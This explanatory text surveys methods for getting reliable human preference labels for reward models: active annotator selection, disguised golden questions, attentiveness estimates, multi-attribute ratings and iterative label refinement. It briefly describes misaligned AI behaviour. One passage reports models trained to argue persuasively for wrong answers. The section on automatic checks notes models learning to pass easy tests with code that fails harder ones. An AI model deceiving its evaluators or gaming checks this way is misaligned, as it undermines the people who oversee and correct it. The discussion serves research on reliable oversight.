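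Freedman and colleagues' system did much better when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random. The advantage was large partly because only one professor was useful, and a random choice reached that professor a third of the time. The system also beat a fixed schedule of questions, but that comparison is weak because the fixed-schedule versions estimated relevance from the professor with a β of 0.01, who picks the better of two papers 3 points apart only 51% of the time.

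In another simulation, COVID-19 tests of different accuracy and price replaced the professors, and the system had to find the best vaccine. A strategy that never paid for a test earned slightly more on average, but it never identified which vaccine worked best. Expensive judgements are worth buying only if the developer will use them long enough to recover their cost.

### Choosing the question and the annotator together

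*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives each annotator a separate β for each field, so a pharmacist can be reliable on medicine and unreliable on poetry. It then picks the next pair of answers and the annotator together, by the highest value of

β²p(1 − p) × zᵀH⁻¹z.

Here z is the difference between the two answers' features, and H is the information from earlier labels about each feature's weight. The first part measures how much this annotator's choice would reveal about the gap. The second is large when the pair differs in features that earlier labels provide little information about. Choosing the highest product shrinks the range of plausible reward weights as much as one label can.

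The researchers tested this on PRISM, with annotators in 14 groups and questions in 22 topics. They estimated each group's β for each topic, then used the method to select 5,000 labels, in batches of 50 or 100 to save computing time. The resulting reward model picked the answer it rated highest from two to four that people had already scored out of 100. The table shows the average score of the answers it picked.

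| What the method chose | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and annotator | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotator only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Question only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Neither (random) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing both beat random selection by 1.0 and 0.5 points, while choosing only the question did worse than random. These gains are small for a method that first needs estimates of β. To make those estimates possible, the researchers set β to 1 for every group in one topic, so they still assumed equal reliability there. Because the scores are people's own ratings, the test doesn't show whether the chosen answers were more often correct.

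The paper also proves that the most reliable annotator isn't always the most informative, and suggests asking people other than lawyers to judge legal answers. That advice is sound only if those people make their mistakes on pairs of answers that are close in quality. If they can't recognise a misquoted statute, they will choose whichever answer reads better, and their mistakes can't be used to measure how much worse the misquoted answer is.

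### Paying for care

A developer can also try to make the same annotators work more carefully. A common method is to hide golden questions, whose answers the developer already knows, among the ordinary ones and pay a bonus to annotators who get them right.

Suppose an annotator gets the bonus for answering at least 9 of 10 golden questions correctly, and is right 95% of the time after reading a pair and 50% of the time when guessing. Someone who reads every pair gets the bonus 91% of the time, someone who reads half of them gets it 19% of the time, and someone who reads none gets it 1% of the time. With a $10 bonus, reading every pair instead of none adds about $9 to the expected bonus. This works only if the annotator can't tell which questions are golden, since otherwise they could read just those ten.

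In their study of golden questions, Liu and colleagues proved that adding more of them helps less than ordinary statistics suggests. When the contract has to keep annotators' effort at the level the company wants, the randomness in who gets the bonus shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 would reduce it by a factor of roughly 2.4. The randomness would shrink exponentially with n if effort were fixed, but a more precise test also lets annotators ease off until they are just above the pass mark.

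They recommend golden questions that have a clear answer and look like the rest of the work. To find them, they use a reward model to select the pairs it is most confident about, and suggest that experts then check the selection. On most of the six datasets, the reward model's choice matched the human label for more than 90% of the pairs in the tenth it was most confident about.

In a test with 90 paid annotators on the recruitment site Prolific, people who answered all the golden questions correctly were also more accurate on the ordinary ones. The accuracy gap between those who passed and those who failed was larger than with obvious checks such as "Please select the first option". Disguised golden questions therefore identify careful annotators better, though we can't tell from this comparison whether a bonus makes anyone more careful.

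Choosing golden questions by a reward model's confidence can fail to catch annotators who miss errors. If the reward model has learned to favour length, the longer answer will win in many of its most confident pairs, and an annotator who judges by length alone will pass. To catch that annotator, the developer needs golden pairs in which the short answer is right and the long one contains a verified error. Writing these pairs takes expert time, which automatic selection was meant to save.

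### Checking votes nobody pays for

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. The user often knows the subject better than a hired annotator would, but has no reason to choose carefully. The developer also can't plant golden questions, because users write their own.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer a share μ of the time, a user with attentiveness a, between 0 and 1, chooses it with probability

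1/2 + a(μ − 1/2).

Suppose μ is 74% and one user picks the stronger model 62% of the time. That user's estimated attentiveness is 0.12/0.24 = 0.5. With 50 votes, this estimate has a standard error of 0.29, so the user could easily be nearly always careful or nearly always careless. If a much weaker second model raised μ to 98%, the standard error for the same user would fall to 0.13.

Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 votes each, using a reward model's preferences as the attentive choice. They trained a Qwen model with DPO, either on all the votes or only on votes from the users with the highest estimated attentiveness. The last column uses true attentiveness, which a developer would not know. Each cell gives the trained model's win rate against the model before training.

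| Models that wrote the answers | μ | All votes | Filtered by estimate | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped only when the two models differed in quality, as the formula predicts. The labels are nearly free, but the developer has to show people some answers from a worse model.

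The users were all simulated, and were either attentive or random. Real users who judge by length would look highly attentive if the stronger model wrote longer answers. People who prefer the weaker model's brevity would look careless, and so would people who ask about subjects the two models handle equally well.

### Asking about each quality separately

One overall choice doesn't show whether an annotator rewarded accuracy or style, so a developer can ask about each separately. NVIDIA did this for HelpSteer2, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compares the results with ordinary preference labels on the same answers. Annotators first rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the preferred answer, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and wrote down why.

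The researchers trained 70-billion-parameter Llama reward models on different parts of this data. The table gives the models' scores on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model rates the better answer higher in each of 2,985 pairs.

| What the reward model learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| All five ratings | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness rating only | 93.0 |
| Which answer was better | 91.5 |
| Which was better, with strong preferences counting more | 92.7 |
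| Helpfulness rating, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |
| Written reasons and the choice | 88.1 |

Separate ratings gave no measurable gain over one rating of helpfulness. On the reasoning pairs, where only one answer is correct, the five ratings scored 95.1 and helpfulness alone scored 95.8. One possible reason is that annotators' overall impression of an answer affects each rating, as Hosking and colleagues found.

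Recording the strength of each preference was more useful, though it gained only about one point. Wang and colleagues multiplied the Bradley-Terry loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Another version, which required the reward gap to exceed the stated strength, scored no higher than ignoring strength. Neither version can correct an annotator who strongly prefers a wrong answer.

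NVIDIA's vendor, Scale AI, had three to five people judge each pair. To combine conflicting labels, NVIDIA averaged the three most similar judgements, then dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. These steps raised agreement (κ) from 0.49 to 0.88 without anyone judging a pair again.

The procedure gives experts no extra weight and can exclude their judgements completely. If three people call the dangerous answer about ibuprofen "better" and a pharmacist calls the warning "much better", the three most similar judgements are the wrong ones, and the pharmacist's is dropped. Dropping disagreements can also reduce the fact-checkers' influence. If three people drawn from the earlier group judge each pair and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts, the correct short answer's share falls from 45% to 36%.

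Letting annotators decline to answer would help more. If the 70% who don't check facts said "I can't tell" when correctness mattered, 88% of the remaining labels would go to the correct short answer. The developer would lose 70% of the labels on such pairs, and annotators would have to recognise what they don't know. NVIDIA's annotators could skip pairs they couldn't rate effectively, but fewer than 10% of the samples had under three usable judgements because of skips or pairs with two invalid answers.

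### Helping annotators check

Giving annotators sources, better tools and more time can lead them to check answers they would otherwise have guessed, but checking may still be slow. At ten minutes per pair, roughly the pace in *PlaylistEval*, 10,000 comparisons would take about 1,700 hours.

An AI assistant that checks facts would be faster, but its mistakes would affect everyone who relies on it. Suppose the 70% of annotators who don't check facts themselves accept the assistant's verdict about which answer is correct. When the assistant is right, the correct short answer gets 88% of the labels. When it is wrong, those annotators think the longer answer is also the correct one, and the short answer's share falls to 28%, compared with 45% without an assistant.

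If the assistant is right on 90% of such pairs, the correct answer gets 82% of the labels overall. But if its mistakes cluster in one field, such as drug interactions, a capable reward model will learn to prefer wrong answers there. A developer could look for such fields by testing the assistant on golden questions before annotators see its advice.

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, models learned to argue persuasively for wrong answers, an extreme example of the danger of training an assistant in a way that rewards being believed. An assistant that quotes the relevant passage gives the annotator something to verify, so the annotator doesn't have to trust the assistant's argument alone.

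### Correcting example answers

Comparisons can also improve the example answers that a model imitates before preference training. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) start with examples that contain mistakes, split them in half and train a model on each half. Each model then answers the prompts in the half it didn't see, so it can't repeat memorised mistakes.

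An annotator compares each new answer with the original example. If the annotator prefers the new answer, that answer can replace the original. In the main experiments, at most 15% of the examples change per round. The developer then trains a fresh model on the revised examples and repeats the process.

A mistaken comparison does limited damage here. Suppose 60% of the original examples and 60% of the new answers are correct, independently of each other. If an annotator picks the correct one with probability q when only one of them is correct, comparing every example changes the share of correct examples by

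0.24 × (2q − 1).

For a correct short answer against a wrong long one, q = 0.45 and the share falls by 2.4 percentage points. Optimising a policy against the same preference at η = 10 would reduce its correct answers from 50% to 13%. Refinement therefore slows the damage from missed errors, but repeated rounds would still make the examples worse.

Ye and colleagues compared refinement with DPO on mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. Small language models wrote the flawed examples and made the unreliable comparisons. Their errors came from faulty reasoning, so this test is more realistic than reversing labels at random. Refinement improved the model in all four combinations of task and model size, while DPO improved it little or not at all.

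With a small drift penalty, DPO taught the policy the annotators' mistakes, but with a large one the policy couldn't move far enough to unlearn the mistakes in the original examples. When the comparisons were perfect, DPO worked too. Replacing examples without using any comparisons made the model worse, so even unreliable judgements helped.

The researchers then hired people, who had one to two minutes to write each example and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. One person explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as an unmapped forest in nature, and an annotator replaced this with a correct explanation from the model. Refinement again beat DPO over two rounds. The results most resembled the simulations with flawed examples and good comparisons, which suggests that people could compare answers to these simple requests well in under a minute.

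In the human experiment, GPT-4o judged the final answers. The examples people wrote were generally shorter than GPT-4's answers to the same instructions, so part of the gain may come from replacing them with longer text. The mathematics and database results avoid this problem because a program checked them. But a developer with such a program could train on its results directly, so the clearest evidence for refinement comes from the tasks that need it least. Ye and colleagues also tested only DPO, not training with a separate reward model.

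### Rubrics and automatic checks

Automatic checks now supply much of the reward for mathematics and code, and their results aren't affected by fatigue or confident prose. Their weakness is that they check only part of the work. A check of the final number accepts a lucky guess, and a model can learn to pass easy tests with code that fails harder ones.

A rubric extends part of this approach to written answers. For the question about ibuprofen and warfarin, the rubric might give 3 points for warning about bleeding and 1 point for clear writing. A person or an LLM judge then grades each item. The developer sets the weight of correctness explicitly, so a long answer can't win on length unless the rubric rewards length. Checking for a warning about bleeding also takes less knowledge than deciding which of two answers is medically sound.

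The expert judgement goes into writing the rubric, so one pharmacist's work can be used to grade every answer to that question. A mistake in the rubric also affects every grade, and an answer can satisfy each item while containing a dangerous claim that the rubric's author didn't anticipate. Developers can learn rubrics from human preferences instead of asking experts to write them, as *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* does, but those rubrics can leave out whatever the people comparing the answers missed.

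Human preferences remain important where answers cannot be checked, which can be true of only some questions in a field. In psychiatry, a program could check answers to the questions for which Lamparth and colleagues had one verified answer, but not to those on which experienced clinicians disagree. More time, better pay or a more detailed rubric would not remove that disagreement, so a developer who trains on these questions has to decide whose judgement the model should follow.
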